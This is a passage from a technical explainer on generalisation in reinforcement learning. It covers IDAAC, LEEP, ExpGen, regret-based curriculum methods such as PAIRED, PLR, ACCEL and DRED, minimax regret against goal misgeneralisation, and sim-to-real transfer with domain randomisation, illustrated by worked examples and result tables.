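Raileanu and Fergus could not solve this just by separating the networks, because agents with fully separate networks had learned badly even on their training levels. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, so a shared network learns many of its useful features from the critic's task. IDAAC gives the policy's network a substitute task, which is to predict the advantage of each action. The network maximises

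J = J_PPO + α_s S − α_a L_A − α_i L_E

where J_PPO is the usual PPO objective, S is the entropy bonus, L_A is the mean squared error of the advantage predictions, and each α is a fixed weight. The critic trains separately to predict returns.

The term L_E discourages the policy's features from revealing how far the episode has gone. Another network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first came earlier. The discriminator trains to get the order right, while the policy's network trains to keep it guessing by minimising

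L_E = −½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

With natural logarithms, L_E is 1.20 when D is 0.9. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when D is 0.5, where the discriminator cannot determine the order.

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and reported their scores as percentages of PPO's. In the table, DAAC is IDAAC without the discriminator. UCB-DrAC uses image augmentation, and PPG (phasic policy gradient) alternates ordinary training with phases in which the policy's network learns to predict returns.

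| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Prioritised level replay | 107 | 128 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

The discriminator added less than 2 points on new levels, while scores varied by about 6 points between runs. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the separate networks and the advantage task. Adding the advantage task to a shared network worked less well than DAAC, which uses separate networks, so the separation also helps.

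The averages hide large differences between games, because a game in which PPO scores very little can dominate them. In Zisselman and colleagues' comparison, IDAAC scored more than six times as much as PPO on new levels of *BigFish* but exactly the same as PPO on *Maze*.

### LEEP: an ensemble trained on different levels

LEEP, Ghosh and colleagues' method for the epistemic POMDP, estimates an agent's uncertainty from the disagreement between several policies:

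1. Draw a random sample of the training levels for each policy, with replacement, so that the samples overlap but differ. Ghosh and colleagues used four policies.
2. Let each policy play levels from its own sample.
3. Combine the policies into a linked policy. For each action, take the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescale these values to add up to 1.
4. Update each member with PPO, adding a penalty for differing from the linked policy, and return to step 2.

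The loss for member πᵢ is

loss(πᵢ) = PPO loss(πᵢ) + α × average KL(πᵢ ‖ linked policy)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The linked policy plays the test levels.

Suppose that three members turn left with probability 0.9 at a junction, and the fourth turns right with probability 0.9. The highest probability for each direction is 0.9, so the linked policy turns each way half the time. Averaging the four policies would give a left turn 70% of the time. If all four turned left with probability 0.9, the linked policy would too. It therefore acts more randomly when the members favour different actions, even if only one departs from the rest.

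Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it clearly beat PPO in *Maze*, *Heist* and *Dodgeball*, and matched it in *BigFish*. When trained on only 50 levels of *Maze*, PPO did worse on new levels than its untrained starting policy, but LEEP did not. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty and a version that averaged the policies both did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

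These gains do not extend to most of Procgen. When Zisselman and colleagues ran LEEP on all 16 games, it beat PPO on new levels in only three: *BigFish*, *Heist* and *Maze*. In *StarPilot* it scored 3.2 on new levels against PPO's 24.9, and 5.3 on the training levels against 29.0, so it had failed to learn the game. This may be because LEEP splits its training experience among four policies, while PPO uses all of it to train one.

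### Exploring when the ensemble disagrees

Broader exploration during training helps an agent that knows too little about states away from its usual route. Zisselman and colleagues also use exploration at test time. They found that agents trained only to explore generalise to new levels much better than agents trained for reward. On 200 levels of *Maze*, the generalisation gap was 1.7% for exploration and 38.8% for reward. A plausible reason is that an agent trained to explore has no rewarded route to memorise.

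Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains an exploring policy with a memory, which earns

r = log(distance from the current image to its k-th nearest earlier image in the episode)

One method trains a policy to explore, with a reward that is high when the agent sees something unlike what it has already seen. It separately trains ten policies without memory on the game's own reward. In a new level, the agent follows these ten when enough of them agree on an action. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps, which may bring it to a place where the ten agree again. The number is random so that the exploring policy and the ten don't keep undoing each other's moves forever.

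The table gives scores on new levels of six of the games. In *Maze* and *Heist*, the highest possible score is 10.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| *Heist* | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| *BigFish* | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| *StarPilot* | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| *Plunder* | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
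| *Dodgeball* | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ExpGen helps most in games where the agent has to find its way, while IDAAC helps most in games such as *BigFish* and *Plunder*. Combining them keeps most of both benefits, which is good evidence that the two methods address different causes of the gap. The combination takes more computation because it needs ten reward-seeking policies and an explorer. Zisselman and colleagues also acknowledge that exploring an unfamiliar environment can be dangerous outside a game.

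### Regret

An agent that practises levels it has already mastered learns little, and so does one that practises impossible levels. Methods for unsupervised environment design choose or build training levels automatically, usually to find those with high regret. The regret of policy π on level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best achievable return on θ − R(π, θ)

Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best policy on a single level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low on levels that are too easy, because the agent succeeds, and on impossible levels, because even the best policy fails. It is highest on levels the agent fails but could have solved.

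Suppose a platform game has three kinds of level. In most levels the coin is at the right-hand end, in a few it is in a side room, and in a few others a wall makes it unreachable. The agent sees only part of the level at a time. One policy always runs right, while the other looks into side rooms on the way, which lowers its score by 1 point.

| Level | Share of levels | Best achievable return | Run right: return (regret) | Search: return (regret) |
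|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 90% | 10 | 10 (0) | 9 (1) |
| Coin in a side room | 5% | 10 | 0 (10) | 9 (1) |
| Coin unreachable | 5% | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Average return | | | 9.00 | 8.55 |
| Worst regret | | | 10 | 1 |

Running right has the higher average return, but searching has the lower worst-case regret. With 5% of levels impossible, searching would have the higher average return only if side-room levels made up more than 9.5% of all levels. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is called minimax regret. An adversary that tried to minimise the agent's return rather than maximise its regret could keep choosing the impossible level, where the agent has nothing to learn.

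Minimax regret is not always the better objective. If side-room levels are rare in deployment and missing their coins does no special harm, the policy that runs right earns more reward than the minimax-regret policy.

### PAIRED and prioritised level replay

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a level generator and two agents called the protagonist and the antagonist:

1. The generator builds a level.
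2. Both agents play it.
3. The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's return serves as an estimate of the protagonist's regret.
4. Each agent trains to raise its own return, and the generator trains to raise the estimated regret.

The generator gains nothing from an impossible level, because both agents fail. It earns the most reward from levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to find new weaknesses, so the levels form a curriculum. PAIRED is hard to train well. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) note in *DRED* that well-tuned domain randomisation greatly outperforms generators of this kind.

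Prioritised level replay (PLR) needs no trained generator. It keeps a store of levels and chooses which ones to play again:

1. Play a level and record a score for it, such as the average size of the critic's prediction errors.
2. Add the level to the store or update its score.
3. Choose the next stored level with probability

P = (1 − ρ) P_S + ρ P_R

P_S gives higher probabilities to levels with high scores, P_R gives higher probabilities to levels that the agent has not played recently, and ρ is the weight on P_R. If P_S gives three levels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, P_R gives the third level 100%, and ρ is 0.1, the final probabilities are 54%, 27% and 19%. Without P_R, an old, low score might keep a level out of training long after the agent had forgotten how to solve it.

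Robust PLR also samples new levels from a generator, but it uses them only to estimate regret and trains the agent only on stored levels. ACCEL makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret, so it can gradually build difficult levels that random sampling would rarely produce.

### Estimating regret

Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which is usually unknown. Solving every level first would also defeat the purpose of training. PAIRED uses the antagonist in place of the best policy, but its estimate is zero if both agents have the same weakness.

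Other methods use the agent's own results. MaxMC (maximum Monte Carlo) compares the highest return the agent has achieved on a level with the return it can expect now. If the agent has never solved a level worth 10 points, its highest return there is 0, and the level looks the same as an impossible one. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent did better than its critic predicted. It depends on the critic's accuracy and measures surprise more directly than regret.

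*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, commonly calculated as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and is 0 when it always or never succeeds. Selecting levels this way avoids wasting time on impossible levels, but it also excludes solvable levels that the agent has never solved.

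Two methods from 2026 address other practical difficulties. When a generator receives only one reward for a finished level, it is hard to determine which wall or object made the level useful, and this gets harder as levels grow. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* gives the generator more frequent rewards and introduces a new estimate of regret, maximised negative advantage, that better identifies difficult levels. The combination consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) reduces the number of levels the agent has to play. Its level generator bases levels on a summary of the agent's abilities and learns partly from synthetic data.

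### How much does the network know about the level?

Garcin and colleagues suggest that level replay improves generalisation because it leaves less information in the agent's features about which level the agent is in. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then trained a simple classifier to identify the level from features in the last layer that the policy and critic share. The classifier was right 49% of the time for agents that had sampled levels evenly and 35% for agents that had used level replay, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

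Across all games and sampling methods, the amount of information about the level's identity had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. Researchers can therefore measure this information to get a rough warning of overfitting without testing on new levels.

Replay reduces the information the network stores about which level it is in by choosing levels less often when the critic's prediction errors on them are small. The critic can predict returns perfectly only if it recognises the level, so small errors are a sign that the network has begun to memorise it.

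Removing as much information about the level as possible is not a good strategy, however. Garcin and colleagues also tried favouring the levels that were hardest for their classifier to identify. The classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the generalisation gap was the smallest of all, but scores on new levels were the worst because the agents had learned less in training. Some of the information is unavoidable. In their assembly-line example, even features that only separate good parts from defective ones reveal something about the level if some levels have more defective parts than others.

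### Training on the wrong levels

Choosing levels by score changes the mix of levels that the agent trains on, which can itself cause a distribution shift. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the current levels shape the agent and the agent's results determine the next levels. The training data therefore change both because the agent behaves differently and because the levels are different.

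In the DRED study, Garcin and colleagues found such a shift in *Miner*, one of three Procgen games in which replay did not beat even sampling on new levels. Adding training levels raised test scores under even sampling. Under replay the gap also shrank, but only because scores on the original training levels fell. The agents still did well on the mixture that replay had chosen. To detect this, Garcin and colleagues propose the shift-induced gap:

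shift gap = average return on the chosen mixture − average return on the original training levels

The danger is greater when a method generates new levels. Garcin and colleagues built a grid world in which moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it. The agent sees only neighbouring cells, so it should follow the moss. A generator that places tiles at random can produce levels with the opposite pattern, and training on these teaches the agent to ignore or avoid the moss.

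Agents trained with robust PLR or ACCEL had small generalisation gaps in this world but did badly on both the 512 starting levels and new ones. An earlier version of the study, *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023), calls this over-generalisation. The agents had learned to solve the generated levels, so their failure resembled goal misgeneralisation more than a lack of skill.

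DRED (data-regularised environment design) keeps generated levels closer to the starting levels. A generative model learns from the starting levels and blends pairs of them into new ones. The agent trains on a mixture of both, with few generated levels at first. On new levels, it earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method, and on levels with nine times the area, it solved three times as many. Starting ACCEL from the same 512 levels was not enough, because its edits soon produced levels unlike them. These results come from a grid world designed to expose this problem, so they do not show how often it occurs elsewhere.

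### Minimax regret against wrong goals

An adversary that looks for levels with high regret should be good at exposing an agent with the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a version of this claim. It calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can earn less than the best possible return, as when the coin is in a side room.

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce a policy with the wrong goal. This can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than ε, the allowed shortfall from the best average return.

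Minimax regret gives a stronger guarantee. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum achieves a return at most ε below the optimum on any level. The same bound holds for any mixture of those levels, however common the distinguishing levels become in use. If the policy sees only part of the level, as in the coin example, the guarantee is weaker because some regret is unavoidable.

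The guarantee has several conditions:

- The generator must be able to produce distinguishing levels. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every possible level, running right has no regret anywhere.
- The reward must be correct in those levels, including rare ones that the designer may not have considered.
- The adversary must find levels with nearly the highest regret, which requires a good search method and a good estimate of regret.

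The researchers tested how well current methods meet the last condition in three grid worlds based on earlier experiments with cheese, keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, domain randomisation also worked at about 1%.

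ACCEL was robust at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels when researchers used a graph algorithm to give it the exact best return for each level. When it instead estimated that return from the agent's own best results, it did worse than domain randomisation in the game of keys and chests. High returns on that game's distinguishing levels are hard to achieve by chance, so the estimates were too low and misdirected the search. This shows that current methods are limited by how well they estimate regret, as well as by how well they find unusual levels.

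Robust PLR cannot replay a type of level that its generator never produces, but ACCEL can sometimes create one by editing other levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further test where the edits could do this, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the original generator produced no distinguishing levels.

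### Are more levels enough?

If a generator can easily produce varied levels, training on more of them is the best first step. Having more levels makes memorising any one of them less useful, whatever feature the agent would have recognised it by, and requires no new loss or estimate of regret. In CoinRun, training on 4,000 levels nearly closed the gap for the deeper network.

Adding training levels can still help after the gap has closed. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on *CoinRun-Platforms*, a harder game with several coins scattered across each level.

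| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The gap was already small at 6,400 levels, but the score on new levels rose by another 40% with an unlimited supply.

Extra levels help much less if they repeat the same misleading pattern, such as a coin that is always at the far right. The designer has to vary the coin's position, and if levels with the coin elsewhere are rare, regret-based selection can make them more common in training.

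Changes to the learner are most useful when new levels are hard to produce. A simulator for household robots may depend on 3D scans of real rooms, and one for self-driving cars on maps of real cities. Separate networks and augmentation need no further scans or maps. DRED could in principle generate new variations from a limited collection, but Garcin and colleagues tested it only in a grid world, where a level is far simpler to describe than a room or a city.

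## When does training in simulation carry over to the physical world?

In most video-game experiments, the same program generates the training and test levels. A robot trained in simulation, however, has to work with real motors, cameras and floors, which its simulator only approximates. Its skills carry over if they do not depend on the simulator's errors. Designers can correct the errors or train a policy that tolerates them.

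### Where a simulator and a robot differ

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates differences between the simulator and the physical world from differences in a policy's performance, because a simulator can be wrong in many ways without harming a particular policy. The paper traces the differences between environments to dynamics, sensing, actuation and the design of the whole system, including how episodes start and how the designer measures success. The table applies this division to a robot arm that puts mugs on a shelf.

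| Part | Example of a difference | Way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Real fingertips deform and the mug slips, while simulated ones are rigid | Replay the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and compare the movements |
| Sensing | The real depth camera loses the edges of the mug | Compare real and simulated images of the same scene |
| Actuation | A real motor reaches the commanded speed late | Command known speeds and record the speeds that result |
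| Starting conditions | The simulator always stands the mug upright, but people leave mugs on their sides | Start simulated runs from positions recorded in the real kitchen |
| Test of success | The simulator knows exactly where the mug is, but the real system has to estimate it | Apply both tests to the same recorded runs |

The replay check gives a single number, the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over T steps:

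replay error = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

A large replay error can come from the motors that carry out the commands, as well as from errors in the simulated physics. Checking the motors separately helps to locate the fault.

A robot's starting point can affect how often it succeeds. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, search a floor of a university building for everyday objects. Spot succeeded in 19 of 33 trials from one starting point and 11 of 33 from another.

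Success can also be measured wrongly on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) counted a run as successful if a wheeled robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. The robot's own wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 cm on average, which was too inaccurate to determine whether a run had succeeded. The researchers added a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 cm.

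A single figure for the sim-to-real gap combines differences in observation, dynamics and actuation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting these separately, along with how much real-world adaptation the robot received.

### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested whether agents that do well in simulation also do well on a robot. They trained nine agents in a simulator called Habitat to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. They then scanned a laboratory room in 3D, imported the scan into Habitat, and ran every agent on the same routes in both the real room and the simulated copy. The 405 runs on the robot took about 40 hours.

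All but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in the simulated copy, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so the simulated scores were almost useless for choosing an agent.

One cause was that Habitat lets an agent that hits a wall at an angle slide along it, whereas the real robot stops on contact. The agents had learned to cut corners by sliding around obstacles. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line crossed a wall. Some measured paths were therefore shorter than the shortest possible route, which is direct evidence that the agents exploited an error in the simulator.

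The researchers then tested the same agents with different simulator settings. With sliding switched off, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. They chose this setting from 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise because it gave the best match for these nine agents, so the correlation for new agents might be lower.

Kadian and colleagues also found the effect of sliding in a larger set of scanned buildings. They scored agents from 0 to 1, giving more credit to successful runs with short paths. The three agents trained with sliding scored between 0.56 and 0.66 when they could slide, and between 0.32 and 0.36 when they could not.

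However, the agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the same score in the real room, while the six trained without it averaged 0.55. Those six had also trained with movement noise, so the comparison doesn't show whether training with sliding helped or hurt. The study is stronger evidence that sliding makes simulated tests misleading than that it affects training.

Sliding is still on by default in Habitat. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) lists the settings in several public codebases and reports that all except FGPrompt turn it off.

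Simulated tests of robot arms and hands can be misleading too. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a simulated benchmark correlated at −0.475 with scores on real robots, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. In simulations that closely matched the real tests, the correlation was 0.895. These policies had learned from demonstrations on real robots, not by reinforcement learning, so the result is about testing in simulation rather than training there.

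### When a simpler simulator works better

Simulating less of the physics may help if agents exploit errors in it. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer the legged robot Spot through unfamiliar buildings, using two kinds of simulation. One modelled the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The other moved the robot directly to where its commanded speed would take it, unless something was in the way.

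They tested the policies in an office lobby not used in training, with 15 real runs for each row of the table. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Success in simulated lobby | Success in real lobby | Near-collisions per real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, detailed physics | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, detailed physics | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
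| Habitat, simple motion | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. First, the simple simulation is much faster. In one comparison, it ran 500 million steps of training in three days, while the detailed one ran 50 million in seven. Second, policies trained with detailed physics seemed to overfit to it. One such policy for a smaller robot succeeded in 49.8% of episodes in Habitat but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The researchers did not give both kinds of policy the same amount of experience, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and overfitting.

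They then added some realism to the simple simulation. They gave the real Spot 6,000 random speed commands, measured how far its actual speed differed from each, and added random errors of similar size during training. The policies still succeeded every time, and their path-efficiency score rose from 83% to 88–89%. Realism helped when it came from measurements of the robot and did not slow training much.

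The simple simulation was enough because Spot's built-in controller converts commands such as "walk forward at half a metre per second" into leg movements, so the policy only had to choose where to go. A policy that directly controls a robot's legs, or the fingers of a robot hand turning an object, still needs a simulator with detailed contact physics.

### Domain randomisation

Some errors are hard to correct because the true value is unknown or changes over time. The friction of a floor, for example, depends on what people have spilled on it. Domain randomisation trains a policy across many possible values:

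1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as friction, mass, motor delay or lighting, and a range or probability distribution for each.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for each parameter and set up the simulator with those values.
3. Let the agent act until the episode ends, with the values held constant.
4. Update the policy to increase its average return over the sampled simulators, then go back to step 2.

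In the notation of the contextual MDP, the sampled values are the context c, and training maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c)

Training an agent on random levels of a game has the same objective, except that here the context describes physics and appearance as well as layout. Methods that adaptively choose game levels change p(c) during training, as do some of the robot methods below.

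Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, recommend randomising only a few parameters at first, choosing ones that strongly affect the task, because the computation needed to estimate the average return grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They explain that most designers change the values only between episodes to avoid unrealistic motion. If the cubes in a stack changed size at every step, for example, they would overlap or separate, and moving them back into place would make the stack move in ways no real stack does. Random forces are an exception, as designers often apply them throughout an episode to imitate disturbances such as gusts of wind.

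The sampled values need not all be realistic. Training with random colour patterns that no real object has can make object detectors more robust. But a negative mass is useless, and may crash the physics engine. A designer can avoid negative masses by sampling the logarithm of the mass, since converting a logarithm back always gives a positive number.

### A crate on two floors

A policy that cannot tell which values are in force has to compromise between them. Suppose a robot pushes a crate across a floor that may be slippery or rough. The right force for a push is 1 unit on the slippery floor and 3 on the rough one. A push with force f earns

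reward = 1 − (f − right force)²

The two floors look the same and are equally common in training. Each episode has ten pushes, and the crate comes to rest after each one.

A policy without memory cannot distinguish the floors. Its expected reward per push with force f is 1 − ½(f − 1)² − ½(f − 3)², which reaches its maximum of 0 at f = 2. A policy with memory can also start with a force of 2, but it then identifies the floor from the crate's movement and uses the right force for the other nine pushes.

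| Policy | Return on slippery floor | Return on rough floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the slippery floor | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Randomised, without memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised, with memory | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Knows the friction from the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Randomisation helps even without memory, because it avoids the loss of 30 on the rough floor. But the compromise loses 1 point on every push, so in an episode of 1,000 pushes the policy without memory would fall 1,000 points short of the best possible return, while the policy with memory would still be only 1 point short.

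### How the loss grows with the length of the task

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analyse how this loss grows with H, the number of steps in an episode. They define the sim-to-real gap as the best achievable expected return in the real system minus the policy's own expected return there, without using the policy's score in simulation.

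In the simplest version of the theory, each episode runs in one of M simulators, chosen at random, and the agent does not know which. This has the same structure as the epistemic POMDP, except that the designer chooses the probabilities. Training finds the policy with the highest average return, and that policy may use memory. An episode's return is at most H, so the gap cannot be larger than H.

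The results depend on how different the simulators are and whether the agent can recover from its mistakes:

- **Distinct simulators.** Suppose that for any two simulators there is some action whose results differ by at least a fixed amount. The gap then grows no faster than log³H, because an agent can try the informative actions, identify the simulator and act optimally from then on.
- **Similar simulators.** If some simulators may be almost identical, the gap grows no faster than about √H, ignoring logarithmic factors.
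- **Irreversible mistakes.** Both of these results require a bounded diameter, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited average number of steps. Without this condition, the gap can be of order H.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an agent loses d points per step when it treats one simulator as the other, and random variation means it needs about 1/d² steps to tell them apart. It then loses about d × 1/d² = 1/d points before it identifies the simulator, or dH points if the episode's H steps run out first. The loss is largest when d = 1/√H, where both expressions equal √H. For an episode of 10,000 steps, this is 100 points, or 1% of the maximum. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy there is some set of simulators for which the gap is at least of order √H.

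A robot facing two identical doors illustrates why the diameter matters. One door leads to a room where every step earns 1 point, and the other leads to a pit with no reward and no way out. The doors are reversed in half of the simulators. Under any policy, the robot has at least an even chance of choosing the pit in one of the two arrangements, so its expected loss in that arrangement is about H/2. Memory cannot help because the robot learns which door leads to the pit only after going through one.

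Part of the proof also shows a drawback of adding more simulators. Suppose there are M simulators and some policy comes within C points of the best possible return in each. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's average shortfall is also at most C. But most of the shortfall may occur in the one simulator that matches reality, where it could be as large as M × C. When parameters vary continuously, the share of samples close to the real system replaces 1/M. If only 1% are close, the bound is about 100 × C, plus a small term for the remaining mismatch.

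These results describe how the gap grows but do not predict its size for a particular robot. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, log³H is larger than √H until H reaches about 24 million steps. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives a tighter bound for distinct simulators, in which the gap grows only as M³ log(MH).

The strongest assumption is that one of the simulators models the real system exactly. If every simulator treats the robot's arm as rigid and the real arm bends, none of them is correct and the theorems do not apply, even if the simulators cover the true friction, mass and delay. Agents that move from simulated computer networks to emulated ones face the same problem.

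### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The crate example also shows how the choice of range affects a policy without memory. If the right force varies evenly over a range of width w, the best constant push is the middle of the range, and it loses w²/12 points per push on average. The best push is 2 for both the range from 1.5 to 2.5 and the range from 0 to 4, but the average loss is 0.08 in the narrow range and 1.33 in the wide one. This policy would lose 4 points per push on a floor that required a force of 4, but that weakness shows up in training only with the wide range, because the policy looks almost perfect in the narrow one.

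Memory reduces the drawbacks of training on a wide range of simulations, but it cannot help with impossible tasks. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a robot arm to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. When they varied the peg and hole sizes and the rope widely, many of the simulated tasks had no solution because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short.

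Varying the simulation widely can also make a task too hard to learn. In a simulated drawer-opening task, Chebotar and colleagues varied the sideways position of the cabinet. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer. With larger standard deviations, up to 10 cm, it learned only to reach for the handle. Although it received the handle's position as an input, it failed to learn the whole range of movements in the training time available.

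Heavy randomisation also makes simulated scores harder to interpret. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports that policies often had higher success rates on the real robot than in heavily randomised simulations. Several competing methods did well in simulation but did not transfer reliably.

### Setting the ranges with real data

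System identification finds the simulator parameter values that best reproduce a robot's recorded movements. Accurate values reduce the need for randomisation, but several combinations may fit the recordings equally well. For example, Chebotar and colleagues found that changing how easily a joint gives way could partly cancel a change in its damping. System identification also cannot make up for physics that the simulator leaves out. Engineers may therefore train a neural network, which Aljalbout and colleagues call a learned residual model, to predict and correct the simulator's errors.

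Other methods fit a whole distribution of parameter values. SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, alternates between training and adjusting the simulator:

1. Train a policy in simulation with the current distribution.
2. Run it on the real robot three times.
3. Run it in thousands of simulations with different parameter values, and compare each with the real runs.
4. Shift the distribution towards the values that gave the closest match, with a limit on the size of the change, and return to step 1.

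The limit matters because the policy learned under the old distribution, so its behaviour may say little about very different parameter values.

In the peg task, the first policy missed the hole. After two rounds of adjustment with SimOpt, which took six real runs, the new policy succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. A real drawer-opening robot needed one round and then succeeded in all 20 trials. SimOpt calculates rewards only in simulation, and nobody had to measure the rope's stiffness. Its main disadvantage is that a partly trained policy has to run on a real robot, which could be dangerous with a heavy machine.

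Fickinger and colleagues study a safer alternative called offline domain randomisation, which uses recordings that already exist. It chooses the distribution p that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

maximise Σ log E[P_c(s′ | s, a)], with c drawn from p

Here P_c(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a simulator with parameters c would produce the recorded next state s′. They prove that, with enough data, the fitted distribution shrinks to the true parameter values, which gives a single simulator, as in system identification. This requires that the recordings distinguish the true values from all others and that some setting of the simulator matches the real system. The theorems cover only the fitted parameters and do not guarantee that a policy trained with those parameters will succeed.

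Online adaptation estimates a robot's conditions while it is working, so it can detect changes that older recordings cannot show, such as a heavier load or a worn-out motor. In rapid motor adaptation, a policy trains in simulation together with a network that learns to summarise the current dynamics, using information that only the simulator can provide. On the real robot, the policy adjusts its actions to the network's current estimate. Like the crate-pushing policy with memory, it can adapt quickly without further training, but only if its original training included the relevant kinds of variation.

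Engineers can combine these methods. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend making the simulator as accurate as practical, training the policy to tolerate the remaining errors, testing it on the real robot, and then adjusting the simulator and retraining.

### Trials on real robots

Randomised simulation is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. Muratore and colleagues describe this work as arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics.

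The method became popular after two demonstrations with images around 2017. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to avoid collisions using only computer-generated scenes with varied appearance, and it then flew in real buildings. Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on randomised synthetic images, and it could locate real objects. The detector did not choose any actions, so its success is evidence only about sensing. Soon afterwards, a grasping network trained with domain randomisation succeeded with 92% of unfamiliar objects in simulation and in 80% of real grasps, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026).

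OpenAI applied domain randomisation to a robot hand. In 2018, the hand turned objects between its fingers using a network with memory, trained entirely in simulation with varied friction and appearance. In 2019, a later version solved a Rubik's cube after training with automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI developed for the task. This method starts each parameter with a narrow range and widens it as long as the policy performs well at the edges, so training gets harder as the policy improves. Starting narrow avoids some of the problems of a wide initial range, but *Physical AI* notes that the method can only vary the parameters the designer has selected.

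Policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. Aljalbout and colleagues cite this work as a success for both system identification and domain randomisation. It shows that simulation can prepare a robot for very fast and precise control, but it doesn't show how much randomisation contributed.

A more recent experiment does isolate the effect of randomisation, though only in simulation. *VLK* (2026) trained four versions of a humanoid robot that walks using images from its own camera, and tested each under varied lighting and camera settings.

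| What varied in training | Successful walks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Lighting | 87% |
| Camera and lighting | 90% |

Lighting accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The test used the same two kinds of variation as the training, so it does not show how the robot would perform under other changes.

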